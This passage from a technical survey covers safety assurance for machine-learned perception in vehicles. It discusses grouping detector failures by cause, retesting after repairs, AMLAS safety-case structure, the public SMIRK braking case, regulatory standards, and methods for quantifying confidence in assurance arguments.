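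Heatmaps were more competitive on failures that the team hadn't created. On these failures, a combination using HUDD's heatmaps produced the purest clusters, with an average purity of 92%, compared with 87% for the recommended combination. However, the heatmap combination found 91% of the presumed causes, while the recommended combination found them all.

The number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of causes. For the same 29 combinations of network and cause, one method produced 19 clusters and the recommended one produced 174. Engineers writing a safety argument therefore shouldn't use the number of clusters as a count of a network's weaknesses.

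Rare causes are the hardest to find, and no method did well when a cause accounted for less than 5% of the failures. This seriously limits how well estimates can be corrected. If only 0.1% of the test scenes in the earlier example were backlit, a test with 10,000 images would include about 10 backlit scenes, and about 2 of the 52 failures would be backlit. The measured failure rate would be 0.5%, while the rate in operation would still be 2.5%. The estimate would need a larger correction than before, but the cause would be much harder to find.

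Other causes of failure aren't covered by any existing setting or label. A comparison of HUDD's clusters with simulator settings showed that some drowsiness-detection failures involved narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which no setting controlled. Some head-pose failures involved visible teeth. SEDE found no failing simulator images for one cluster, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator couldn't draw. A person looking at the images can notice causes that a search restricted to existing settings or labels would miss. The eye-shape example also shows that such causes can affect one group of people far more than others.

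### Which failures deserve an explanation

A team can't investigate every failure, so it must prioritize. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) distinguishes debug testing, which aims to find as many bugs as possible, from operational testing, which focuses on the bugs that users will encounter most often. HUDD is closer to debug testing because it duplicates retraining images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, which gives a rare cause of failure as much weight as a common one.

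Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that the operational profile should determine which faults take priority. They cite a study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of use to appear. In the backlit example, a complete repair would reduce the failure rate in operation by about 2 percentage points. Repairing a fault that always causes a failure but affects only one scene in 100,000 would reduce it by 0.001 percentage points.

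Safety depends on the harm failures cause as well as their frequency, though. Attaoui and colleagues point out that objects left in child seats may be very common but cause only false alarms, while misreading a driver's gaze could hide that the driver isn't watching the road. It would be better to rank conditions by the product of their frequency, failure rate and expected harm.

Zhao and colleagues propose a loop with five steps:

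1. Estimate the operational profile and build a data set that follows it.
2. Select images that are both common in operation and likely to be near a failure.
3. Search around each image for natural-looking variants that the network gets wrong.
4. Retrain the network on these failures.
5. Assess its reliability, and use the result to adjust the next search.

The team repeats steps 2 to 5 until the network is reliable enough. The loop has no explanation step, but failure grouping would fit between steps 3 and 4, where it could show whether a hundred failures have one cause or many. It could also help with a limitation of step 3, which searches only near existing images. If a group of failures suggests that backlight is the problem, the team can photograph new backlit scenes.

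Zhao and colleagues presented the loop as a research plan, without experiments. Huang, Zhao and colleagues later implemented parts of it in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) and found that networks were more robust after retraining. However, they estimated the input distribution from training data, which Zhao and colleagues had warned often differs from the operational profile. The improvement was also in accuracy on deliberately altered images, so it doesn't show that the networks would fail less often on ordinary ones.

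| Part of the exchange | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Grouping failures by cause | Experiments with known causes on six networks |
| Turning groups into rules | Experiments on three in-car networks with two simulators |
| Retraining on the groups | Higher accuracy, measured on the test sets that supplied the failures |
| Choosing failures by how common the inputs are | Experiments with a distribution estimated from training data |
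| Correcting a failure rate for a discovered cause | Simple arithmetic, with no field test among these studies |
| The complete loop | A proposal |

The most useful missing experiment would be to correct an estimated failure rate to account for a discovered cause of failure, then compare the corrected estimate with the failures counted in real operation.

### Testing again after a repair

Once a team has used a test set to find and repair faults, that set can no longer give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, even if every repair works perfectly.

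Suppose a detector has 100 separate weaknesses. Each affects one input in 10,000, and the detector always fails on those inputs, so its failure rate is 1%. A test with 10,000 images will include examples of about 63 of these weaknesses. The team repairs all 63 and reruns the test on the same images, with no failures. The zero-failure rule would now put the failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But the other 37 weaknesses remain, so the true rate is 0.37%, about twelve times that bound. The test can't reveal them because none of its images trigger them.

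Grouping failures by cause could in principle be used to estimate what the test missed. The Good-Turing formula, often used to estimate the number of undiscovered species, divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of test images. In this example, about 37 weaknesses would appear exactly once, which gives 37 / 10,000, or 0.37%, the correct value. But the software would have to recognise a cause from a single image, and Attaoui and colleagues note that DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in their recommended combination, may treat very small groups as noise.

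In the published retraining results, Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to failures from the same test set they later used to measure the improvement. The random alternatives didn't use those failures, so HUDD's small advantage may be partly due to this reuse.

The problem is greater for SEDE, which used the same 500 photographs of one person to find failures in its two head-pose networks, select the best of three retrained networks, and measure the gain in accuracy. One head-pose network's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 69.7%. This rise is too large to attribute to the selection alone, but it shows an improvement for one face rather than for drivers in general.

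Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing from assessment testing, and a team should keep separate images for each. The team can reuse one set during the repair rounds if it reserves another for the final assessment. If the detector fails that assessment and the team uses the failures for another repair, it needs a new reserved set. Step 5 of Zhao and colleagues' loop has the same problem, because each assessment guides the next search.

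### Counting the same images twice

Reusing images can also make a failure rate look too high. Suppose software examines 100 descriptions, such as "cyclist at dusk", with 50 images each, and the detector's true failure rate is 5% in every group. There is about a 70% chance that at least one group has a measured rate of 14% or more. A team that reports the worst group would then mistake chance for a weakness in the detector. A statistical check such as the one in *GH-ESD* can prevent this only if it accounts for the number of descriptions examined or uses new images. The failure rate for a suspected cause should be measured on images other than the ones that suggested it.

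Double counting can also make a safety argument look stronger than it is. Suppose the argument cites both a low failure rate on a test set and heatmaps of the same images that highlight people rather than the background. If each kind of evidence had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous weakness, independently of the other, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if they miss it because the test set contains no backlit people, both miss it whenever either does. The chance that both miss it is then still 20%, so the heatmaps add nothing, however faithful they are. Heatmaps of images from separate recordings could add evidence if those recordings cover conditions missing from the test set.

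## Building the safety argument

A safety argument ties each piece of evidence to the claim it supports, so it can reveal dependencies that aren't visible in a folder of test reports, such as two reports that rest on the same images. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a reusable argument structure for learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a stop-sign detector.

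### The six stages of AMLAS

Each stage produces documents and fills in a GSN template for part of the argument. Together, these parts form a safety case for the component. AMLAS doesn't prescribe a failure probability, but it has natural places to include one. It mentions interpretability only in passing. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) lists where explanations can help, and the last column of the table follows that list.

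| Stage | Evidence | Place for a failure estimate | Use of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, traced to hazards | Sets the target | None listed |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements | Puts the target in terms that testers can measure | None listed |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and three separate data sets | Records how often conditions occur | Finding weaknesses in the data |
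| 4. Learning | Development log and internal test results | Compares candidate models | Helping to design the model |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests and, where possible, formal proofs | Provides the main estimate | Finding weaknesses in the model |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the real hardware, a log of assumptions, monitoring | Checks that the estimate still applies | Understanding single decisions |

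In the stop-sign example, stage 1 produces three requirements. When a sign on the vehicle's path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of frames. It must not report non-existent signs in 1% or more of frames, and it must locate real signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position. Analysts derive such figures from the number of missed signs they would accept per 1,000 miles, the number of signs along the road and the number of frames that show each sign. A detector could meet the 95% requirement and still miss one sign in twenty in every frame that shows it.

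Stage 2 replaces the three requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The score must be at least 0.90, and must stay there across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Paterson and colleagues say the team must justify the threshold by showing that the original requirements hold. This justification is essential because a detector that finds 90% of the signs, with perfect positions and no false alarms, has an average precision of 0.90 and would pass, even though it misses twice as many signs as stage 1 allows.

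In stage 3, the team defines what makes the data relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example uses images from Germany for a car that will drive in the UK, so the team has to remove German signs that don't exist on British roads. Completeness requires images of every viable combination of the listed conditions. There are 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. To show by the zero-failure rule that the miss rate is below 5% in each, the team would need 59 images per combination, or about 100,000 in total.

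A balanced data set must have equal numbers of each road sign, while the verification data for stage 5 should over-represent difficult cases. Neither follows the operational profile, so a team that needs a failure probability has to reweight the results or collect more data.

Engineers who didn't develop the model should control the verification data. After verification, the team may have to compress the network to run it on the vehicle's computer. Compression can reduce the network's accuracy, so the team repeats the tests on that computer in stage 6. The hazard list also has to stay open to additions after release. When hospitals began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, a hazard emerged that the designers hadn't listed. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

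Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised models that finish training before deployment. They list several open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective.

### Five building blocks and a template

AMLAS organises the work, but its fragments don't show how to argue for a particular failure probability. Dong and colleagues provide a CAE template for this, built from five standard blocks that other researchers identified by studying real safety cases. The blocks help to separate deductive steps, whose conclusions must be true if the claims below them are true, from inductive steps, which need judgement.

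| Block | What it does | Deductive? |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Yes, if the parts cover the whole |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | Yes, if they really are equivalent |
| Concretion | Gives a vague term a precise definition | No, someone has to judge the definition |
| Calculation or proof | Derives one value from others | Yes, if the inputs are right |
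| Evidence incorporation | Supports a claim directly with evidence | Usually not |

The template starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe. A substitution replaces this with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. A side-claim must then establish that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The fault tree divides the numerical requirements among the components, including the object detector.

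Dong and colleagues also replace the claim that the detector is "safe enough" with a list of properties. They argue only for reliability and leave the others, including security and interpretability, undeveloped. They divide reliability into four functions. When an object first becomes large enough in the camera's view, the detector must classify it correctly, locate it and do both in time. Afterwards it must keep track of the object.

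A concretion defines correct classification as a failure probability per input, *pmi*, that is below the fault tree's limit with a stated level of confidence. Only safety-related errors count as failures, and an "input" is the image in which an object first appears. This definition makes successive inputs roughly independent, as the statistics require, but it also leaves runs of missed detections out of the claim. Those become a matter for tracking, which, like location and timing, the template leaves undeveloped. Even a perfect argument about *pmi* would therefore support only classification, one of the four functions.

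The lowest level follows the four steps of the estimate, and each modelling assumption becomes a side-claim that needs its own justification. One of these assumptions, that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell, is unchecked. The template doesn't test it, but a reviewer who asks for the evidence behind that side-claim will discover, without redoing the statistics, that it is missing.

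### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

Ward and Habli's pattern could fill the template's blank for interpretability. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three kinds of claim support this:

- **Method:** the explanation is of the right type and faithful enough to the model.
- **Context:** it reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
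- **Format:** the audience can understand it.

They illustrate the pattern with a DeepMind system for diagnosing retinal disease. One network turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types, and another uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral. The audience is clinicians, who get the map in the clinic with each diagnosis. The format suits them because they draw such maps as part of their normal procedure.

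Ward and Habli consider the method faithful by definition, because the system derives its diagnosis from the map. This is true of the overall structure, but the map doesn't explain how either network works. A clinician can notice a wrong map, but can't tell why the system reached a wrong diagnosis from a correct map.

Ward and Habli suggest that an autonomous vehicle may need to provide an explanation only after an incident. A heatmap on the dashboard during emergency braking would only distract the driver. If an explanation is used as evidence in a safety argument, engineers and assessors need it before release, in a setting where they can alter the image and run the network again.

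The pattern does not specify how faithful an explanation must be. Tests with planted cues could provide evidence about the explanation method, and studies with reviewers could provide evidence about the format.

### A worked argument for a camera detector

Suppose an automated shuttle runs on a fixed route and detects people with a camera and a lidar. The camera detector misses a person if it hasn't reported them by the last moment when the shuttle can still stop comfortably.

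The team first runs TCAV, the concept-based explanation method, on the detector. Reflective strips lower the "person" score in most images, but ten other concepts, such as umbrellas and wheelchairs, have no such effect. The team therefore tests people with and without strips separately:

- In 20,000 encounters on the route with people who aren't wearing strips, the detector misses one person. The upper bound on this miss rate is 0.00028.
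- In 1,000 staged encounters with people wearing strips, it misses four. The upper bound is 0.0102.

Each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. According to a survey, 1% of people on the route wear strips. The combined bound is 0.99 × 0.00028 + 0.01 × 0.0102, or about 0.00038, which is below the limit of 1 in 2,000 (0.0005).

| Claim | Support | Type of step |
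|---|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle is acceptably safe for people in its path | Claim 2 | Judgement that this rate is low enough |
| 2. It fails to slow for at most 3 people in a million | Claim 3, plus a limit of 1 in a million each for planning and braking | Deductive, if the three cover every cause |
| 3. The camera and lidar both miss at most 1 person in a million | Claims 4 and 5: 0.002 × 0.0005 | Deductive |
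| 4. The lidar misses at most 2 in 1,000 of the people the camera misses | Different types of sensor and separate training data | Judgement |
| 5. The camera detector misses at most 1 person in 2,000 | Claims 6 and 7: the combined bound of 0.00038 | Deductive |
| 6. Its miss rates with and without strips are below the two bounds | Test counts | Judgement that the tests represent real encounters |
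| 7. At most 1% of people wear strips | Survey | Judgement that the survey is representative |
| 8. Claim 5 will hold if the mix of people changes, as long as few wear strips | TCAV results for the ten other concepts | Judgement that TCAV works here and the list is complete enough |

Test counts alone would probably not have revealed the problem with strips. A random sample of 20,000 people on the route would include about 200 with strips, and at a miss rate of 0.4% the detector would miss fewer than one of them on average.

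Only claim 8, which concerns future changes, relies on the explanation. Any cue that nobody has thought of is already included in the encounters recorded on the route as often as it occurs there, but it could cause a problem if it became more common. The calculation also gives the operator a limit of about 2.2% for the share of people with strips. If the share rose above that, for example because of roadworks, claim 5 would no longer follow.

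Claim 4 is the weakest. To support it with the zero-failure rule, the team would have to observe about 1,500 people whom the camera missed and the lidar detected. A camera detector exactly at its limit would need 3 million encounters to produce that many misses, the same number needed to test claim 3 directly. If the lidar really misses 2 in 100 of these people, the limit in claim 3 is ten times too low, however thoroughly the team has tested the camera. A reviewer could record this as a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a step.

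### SMIRK: a complete safety case in the open

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system whose code, data and safety case are public. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When the radar indicates that the car will hit an object within four seconds, the object-detection network YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of the "safety cage", checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. If it does, and the detection passes some plausibility rules, the car brakes at full power.

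The operational design domain is limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still comprises 34 documents or data sets.

The hazard analysis found two dangers. The system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. The team judged that a driver could easily make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do almost nothing about ghost braking. This is presumably why the requirements are much stricter about false positives than about misses.

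A separate group of engineers tested the detector on 208,884 simulated images that the developers hadn't used.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

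The SMIRK team concludes that the system meets all its requirements. But the requirement in the last row allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, while the team uses a limit of 3% in the results. With the safety cage, the system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The detector alone produces too many false positives, so the system needs the cage. However, the cage increases the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and most of the additional misses involve the male construction worker, one of three simulated people in the test images. The other two are a woman in business clothes and a child. Over all distances, the cage raises the misses for the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, but for the woman from 74 to 87.

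The other two figures account for at most 336 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, so nearly all the worker's misses must be in that range. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range, which gives the worker a miss rate of about 9%. This is above the overall limit of 7%, and a separate requirement is that the detector must recognise people within 50 metres whatever their appearance. The published analysis instead treats children as the most troublesome group.

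The training images contained only people in casual and business clothes, so the cage probably rejected the worker's clothing as unfamiliar. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in all later images, so a single rejection can prevent braking altogether.

The cage compresses and rebuilds the image of the detected object, and rejects the object if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. A map of the differences might have shown whether the clothing was the cause.

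The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. The car started to brake at the first opportunity in all of them, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. Both collisions count as passes because the test requires only that the car starts to brake.

In one collision, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, the speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99, although the pedestrian started 20 metres away. Full braking over that distance should have slowed the car much more, so braking may have started later than the results indicate. Even if all 25 results are correct, they show with 95% confidence only that the system fails to start braking in fewer than about 11% of such scenarios.

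The large number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from 1,848 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and a few with simple shapes, and consecutive frames are very similar. The team chose the mix of people partly to resemble fatal accidents in Sweden and partly to include more women. It didn't estimate an operational profile, so the percentages aren't failure probabilities for any real road.

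The team acknowledges many of the limitations. The simulated road contains only scripted objects, so the detector encounters very few that it could mistake for a person. The simulated radar signals are simplistic. The cage is unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. With the cage, the system detects only 78% of pedestrians at the edge of the image.

SMIRK is still a useful test of AMLAS. Filling in every part of the template didn't prevent the problem with the construction worker, but the published results made it possible for outsiders to find it.

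### What standards and regulators require

The SMIRK team followed a draft of ISO 21448. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* notes that such standards set high-level requirements for a safety case but leave each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The table describes the editions it names, and later revisions may differ.

| Document | Safety case? | Failure number? | Explanation? |
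|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022), road-vehicle hazards without a fault | Yes, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer sets the acceptance criteria and test targets | Recommends checking that decisions depend on relevant data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Yes, an assurance argument for the AI system | No fixed number | Not in general, but the safety analysis must trace the causes of AI errors |
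| UL 4600 (2020), autonomous products | Yes, this is its central requirement | No fixed number, but the developer must define and track safety indicators | No |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency, second AI concept paper (2024) | Not by that name; applicants show that they meet a list of objectives | Existing aviation limits apply to the system | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 (in force since 2021), automated lane keeping | A documented safety concept, which the authority audits | No failure probability; a careful human driver is one benchmark | No |

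None of these documents sets a failure probability that every detector must meet. This is reasonable, since the shuttle's camera, for example, is allowed to miss 1 person in 2,000 only because the shuttle also has a lidar. But a developer can therefore comply by setting a weak target, so reviewers need to examine how the developer chose it.

The aviation agency goes furthest on explanations. Much like Ward and Habli, it distinguishes between audiences, with separate objectives for the engineers and investigators who examine a system and for the people who use it in operation. In November 2025, the agency published a formal proposal that builds on this work.

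The ISO and UL documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them. UN Regulation 157, which covers only automated lane keeping, has legal force in the countries that apply it. In those countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed draft rules that cover automated driving in general and explicitly require a safety case.

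The United States has no such approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, the regulator opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

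NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit query into the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some federal standards don't apply to the car. An audit query isn't a finding that anything is wrong, and the stated scope of this one is narrow. It mentions "related issues", but not how often the car fails to detect a person. Tesla might be able to resolve the certification questions without giving NHTSA a failure estimate, an explanation or a safety argument for its detector.

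## Challenging the argument and measuring confidence in it

The people who write a safety argument usually work for the organisation that wants to use the system, and they know which conclusion the organisation needs. This tempts them to collect evidence for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

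Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified without making this clear to its customer.

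Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice and favour evidence that it is. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as hazard analysis does.

Reviewers don't reliably make up for this bias. Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, and the two reviewers of each case noticed considerably different flaws. With learned components, authors also have more evidence to choose from. For example, a team that tries 13 explanation methods can cite the one whose heatmaps highlight the people in an image.

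Still, the criticism applies more to how people write safety cases than to the idea itself. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". A developer who only has to complete a checklist faces the same temptation, and the checklist gives outsiders less to examine than a published safety case such as SMIRK's.

### Writing doubts into the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 from Claims-Arguments-Evidence, and the method includes a search for doubts about the argument. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) accept that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. To counter this, they propose sceptical debate, which the assurance team records as defeaters.

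A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it or the step between them. Suppose an argument claims that a detector rarely misses people because it missed none of 6,000 in a test:

- **Against the claim:** the detector has since missed several cyclists in service.
- **Against the evidence:** the labellers left out people who were hard to see.
- **Against the step:** all 6,000 people were on crossings, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

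The developers investigate each defeater (a doubt about the argument), if necessary with a small argument that can have defeaters of its own. If they refute the defeater, they keep both the doubt and their answer on record. If the doubt is justified, they have to change the system, collect better evidence or weaken the claim. Any remaining doubt is a residual risk that somebody must explicitly accept. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) describes three corresponding perspectives on a safety case: the positive case for its claims, the active search for doubts, and the risk from doubts that remain.

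The aim is what Chen describes as indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This doesn't require perfect evidence or systems. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby accepts expert opinion if there is evidence that the expert is good, and notes that testing can support the claim "adequately tested" but not "fault free". Test results also need evidence that the method of deciding pass or fail was sound, which for a detector means evidence that the labels were sound.

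Even so, the standard is hard for a learned component to meet. Before Kidd and Spivey's experiment, few reviewers would have asked whether reflective strips could make a pedestrian harder to detect. Chen points out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to divide up a system so that the search for doubts is complete. Chen proposes going through people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment at each phase of development. This could reveal that nobody has considered clothing, but the team would still have to think of reflective strips.

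Waymo has adopted a similar practice for its driverless taxis. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at the company, describes an approach that includes writing limitations and counter-arguments into the safety case. Waymo also assesses credibility by checking whether the argument supports its top claim and whether the underlying evidence is good. This is a reasonable but partial reply to Leveson, because the company still chooses which counter-arguments to write down. An outside reviewer with access to the test data would be a stronger safeguard.

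### From 99.5% to 98.76%

Developers can't always refute or confirm a doubt, so some researchers try to express it as a number. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to do this. In their example, a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. But a check of 1,000 labels finds 3 wrong ones, and the only evidence that the test data are representative is the supplier's statement. Adjusting for both doubts lowers the expected pass rate to 98.76%, and the lower confidence bound falls below the target.

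The calculation starts from the same kind of opinion as CUBICS, with belief, disbelief and uncertainty adding up to 1. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain how to discount an opinion when its source deserves only partial trust. They multiply the belief and disbelief by the degree of trust and move the rest to uncertainty. The following steps reproduce the published result:

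1. **Tests.** The 39,800 passes and 200 failures give a belief of 0.9950, a disbelief of 0.0050 and an uncertainty of only 0.00005.
2. **Labels.** The 997 correct labels and 3 wrong ones give a trust of 997/1,002, or 0.995. Discounting by this lowers the belief to 0.9900 and raises the uncertainty to 0.0050.
3. **Representativeness.** There is nothing to count here, so the trust in the supplier has to be a judgement. A value of 0.99 fits the published result. It lowers the belief to 0.9801 and raises the uncertainty to 0.0150.
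4. **Expected pass rate.** Half of the uncertainty counts as success, which gives 0.9801 + 0.0075, or 0.9876.

The two discounts affect the lower bound of the 95% interval much more than the expected value. The bound is about 99.4% for the raw test results and 96.3% after both discounts. The discounted opinion is as uncertain as one based on about 131 tests. Running another million tests would hardly change this, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels and the supplier.

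A direct calculation supports the adjustment for labels. With 97.5% confidence in each bound, the failure rate is below 0.57% if the labels are right, and fewer than 0.88% of the labels are wrong. Even if every wrong label hid a failure, the true pass rate on this kind of data would be at least 98.5%. Subjective logic gives a similar but slightly more cautious lower bound of 98.2% after step 2.

There is no such check for the supplier's word, and the result depends heavily on how much the assessor trusts it.

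| Trust in the supplier | Expected pass rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.99 | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.95 | 96.8% | 89.2% |

An assessor probably cannot tell whether a supplier deserves a trust of 0.99 or 0.95, but the choice moves the lower bound by seven percentage points. The table is most useful for deciding what to do next. Comparing the test data with independent road recordings would help far more than further tests on the supplier's data.

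Other examples also combine counting with judgement. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* describes a measured recall of 98% and a cautious estimate of about 96%. Accounting for the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy, lowers the estimate to 95%. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a detector finds 2,334 traffic cones and misses 106. The counts alone leave an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the researchers add more uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the data.

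### Scoring a whole argument

An argument with hundreds of claims has doubts at every level. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) sorts these doubts by whether they concern context, evidence or inference. Several methods combine such doubts into a confidence score for the top claim.

In a Bayesian network, a reviewer assigns a probability to each piece of evidence and specifies how strongly each claim depends on the ones below it. For example, the claim that the shuttle's camera misses at most 1 person in 2,000 depends on test counts and a survey of reflective strips. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of the counts and 90% sure of the survey, considers both essential, and reserves 2% for doubts about the inference from them to the claim. If these doubts are independent, the belief in the claim is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 84%. If the reviewer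 decides that a wrong survey would only halve the belief in the claim, it rises to 88%.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets a reviewer assign part of their belief to "don't know", which separates missing evidence from contrary evidence in a way that a single probability can't. Its usual rule for combining two sources keeps only the possibilities on which they agree and rescales these to 100%, which can produce absurd results. In a version of Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample, one analyst is 99% sure that glare caused a missed detection and assigns 1% to a dirty lens. Another is 99% sure that rain caused it and also assigns 1% to a dirty lens. Under the rule, the combined belief that the lens was dirty is 100%.

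In a reply cited by Herd and Burton, Audun Jøsang, who developed subjective logic, says that such results come from applying the rule to the wrong kind of situation. Subjective logic offers a range of rules, including the discounting used in the 99.5% example. Herd, Kelly and colleagues have extended it to arguments that contain defeaters.

Goodenough and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the number of defeaters that the developers have eliminated out of all those they identified. Herd and Burton warn that a score of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean 60% confidence, because the two remaining defeaters might be trivial or one of them might invalidate the argument.

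| Method | What the reviewer provides | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Probabilities and the strength of each dependence | One probability | Missing and contrary evidence look the same |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Belief, disbelief and "don't know" | The same three values for the top claim | Conflicting sources can give absurd results |
| Subjective logic | Counts or judgements, and trust in their sources | The same three values, an expected probability and a lower bound | The result depends on the choice of rule and base rate |
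| Counting defeaters | A list of defeaters and which ones are resolved | A count, such as 3 out of 5 | Ignores how serious each defeater is |

### How a score can mislead

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway reviewed the methods then available. They found that researchers usually supported a method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer, not with an experiment or a study of past systems. They constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

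In a later example, Herd and colleagues assess the claim that a classifier doesn't miss construction signs. It found 500 of 510 signs, so the expected success rate is 0.979 if the camera is working within its specified conditions. They judge that condition "very likely true with high confidence", which translates to a probability of 0.911. If the condition doesn't hold, a safeguard has to detect this and switch the function off. They have no information about whether such a safeguard exists, so the claim that it does is completely uncertain.

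The paper's calculation gives the top claim an expected value of 98% and a lower bound of 89.6%. But the law of total probability, which the paper presents as the basis of its method, gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 94%. The published belief is 0.89 and the uncertainty 0.092, so the calculation must have counted nearly all the uncertainty as success. Counting half of it, as in the 99.5% example, gives an expected value of 94% and lowers the bound to about 80%. The published expected value, with no evidence of a safeguard, is therefore the same as it would be if the camera were certain to be working properly.

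Subjective logic can also treat a small chance of a serious problem as if it were a small sample. Suppose a trust of 0.95 in the supplier means there is a 5% chance that the test data are worthless, in which case any pass rate is equally likely. Calculating the lower bound directly from these two possibilities gives 50%, so the subjective-logic bound of 89.2% is far too optimistic. If the chance is 1%, the direct calculation gives 98.0%, and the subjective-logic bound of 96.3% is slightly too cautious.

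Herd and colleagues acknowledge Graydon and Holloway's point that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes. Burton and Herd note that confidence scores are themselves uncertain and depend on subjective judgement. A score shouldn't be the reason for accepting the top claim, but it can help a team find which doubts affect the conclusion most, provided the team varies the inputs and tries more than one rule.

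Graydon and Holloway also complained that nobody had shown whether the methods were practical for large arguments. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, address this by modelling the work involved. They chose a typical size of 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence, based on six published safety cases. They then counted the decisions a user would have to make with a Bayesian network, a Dempster-Shafer method and Certus, their own method, which uses verbal levels of belief such as "low" and "certain". The average case assumes that software supplies sensible defaults and that only one step in five needs the full set of decisions.

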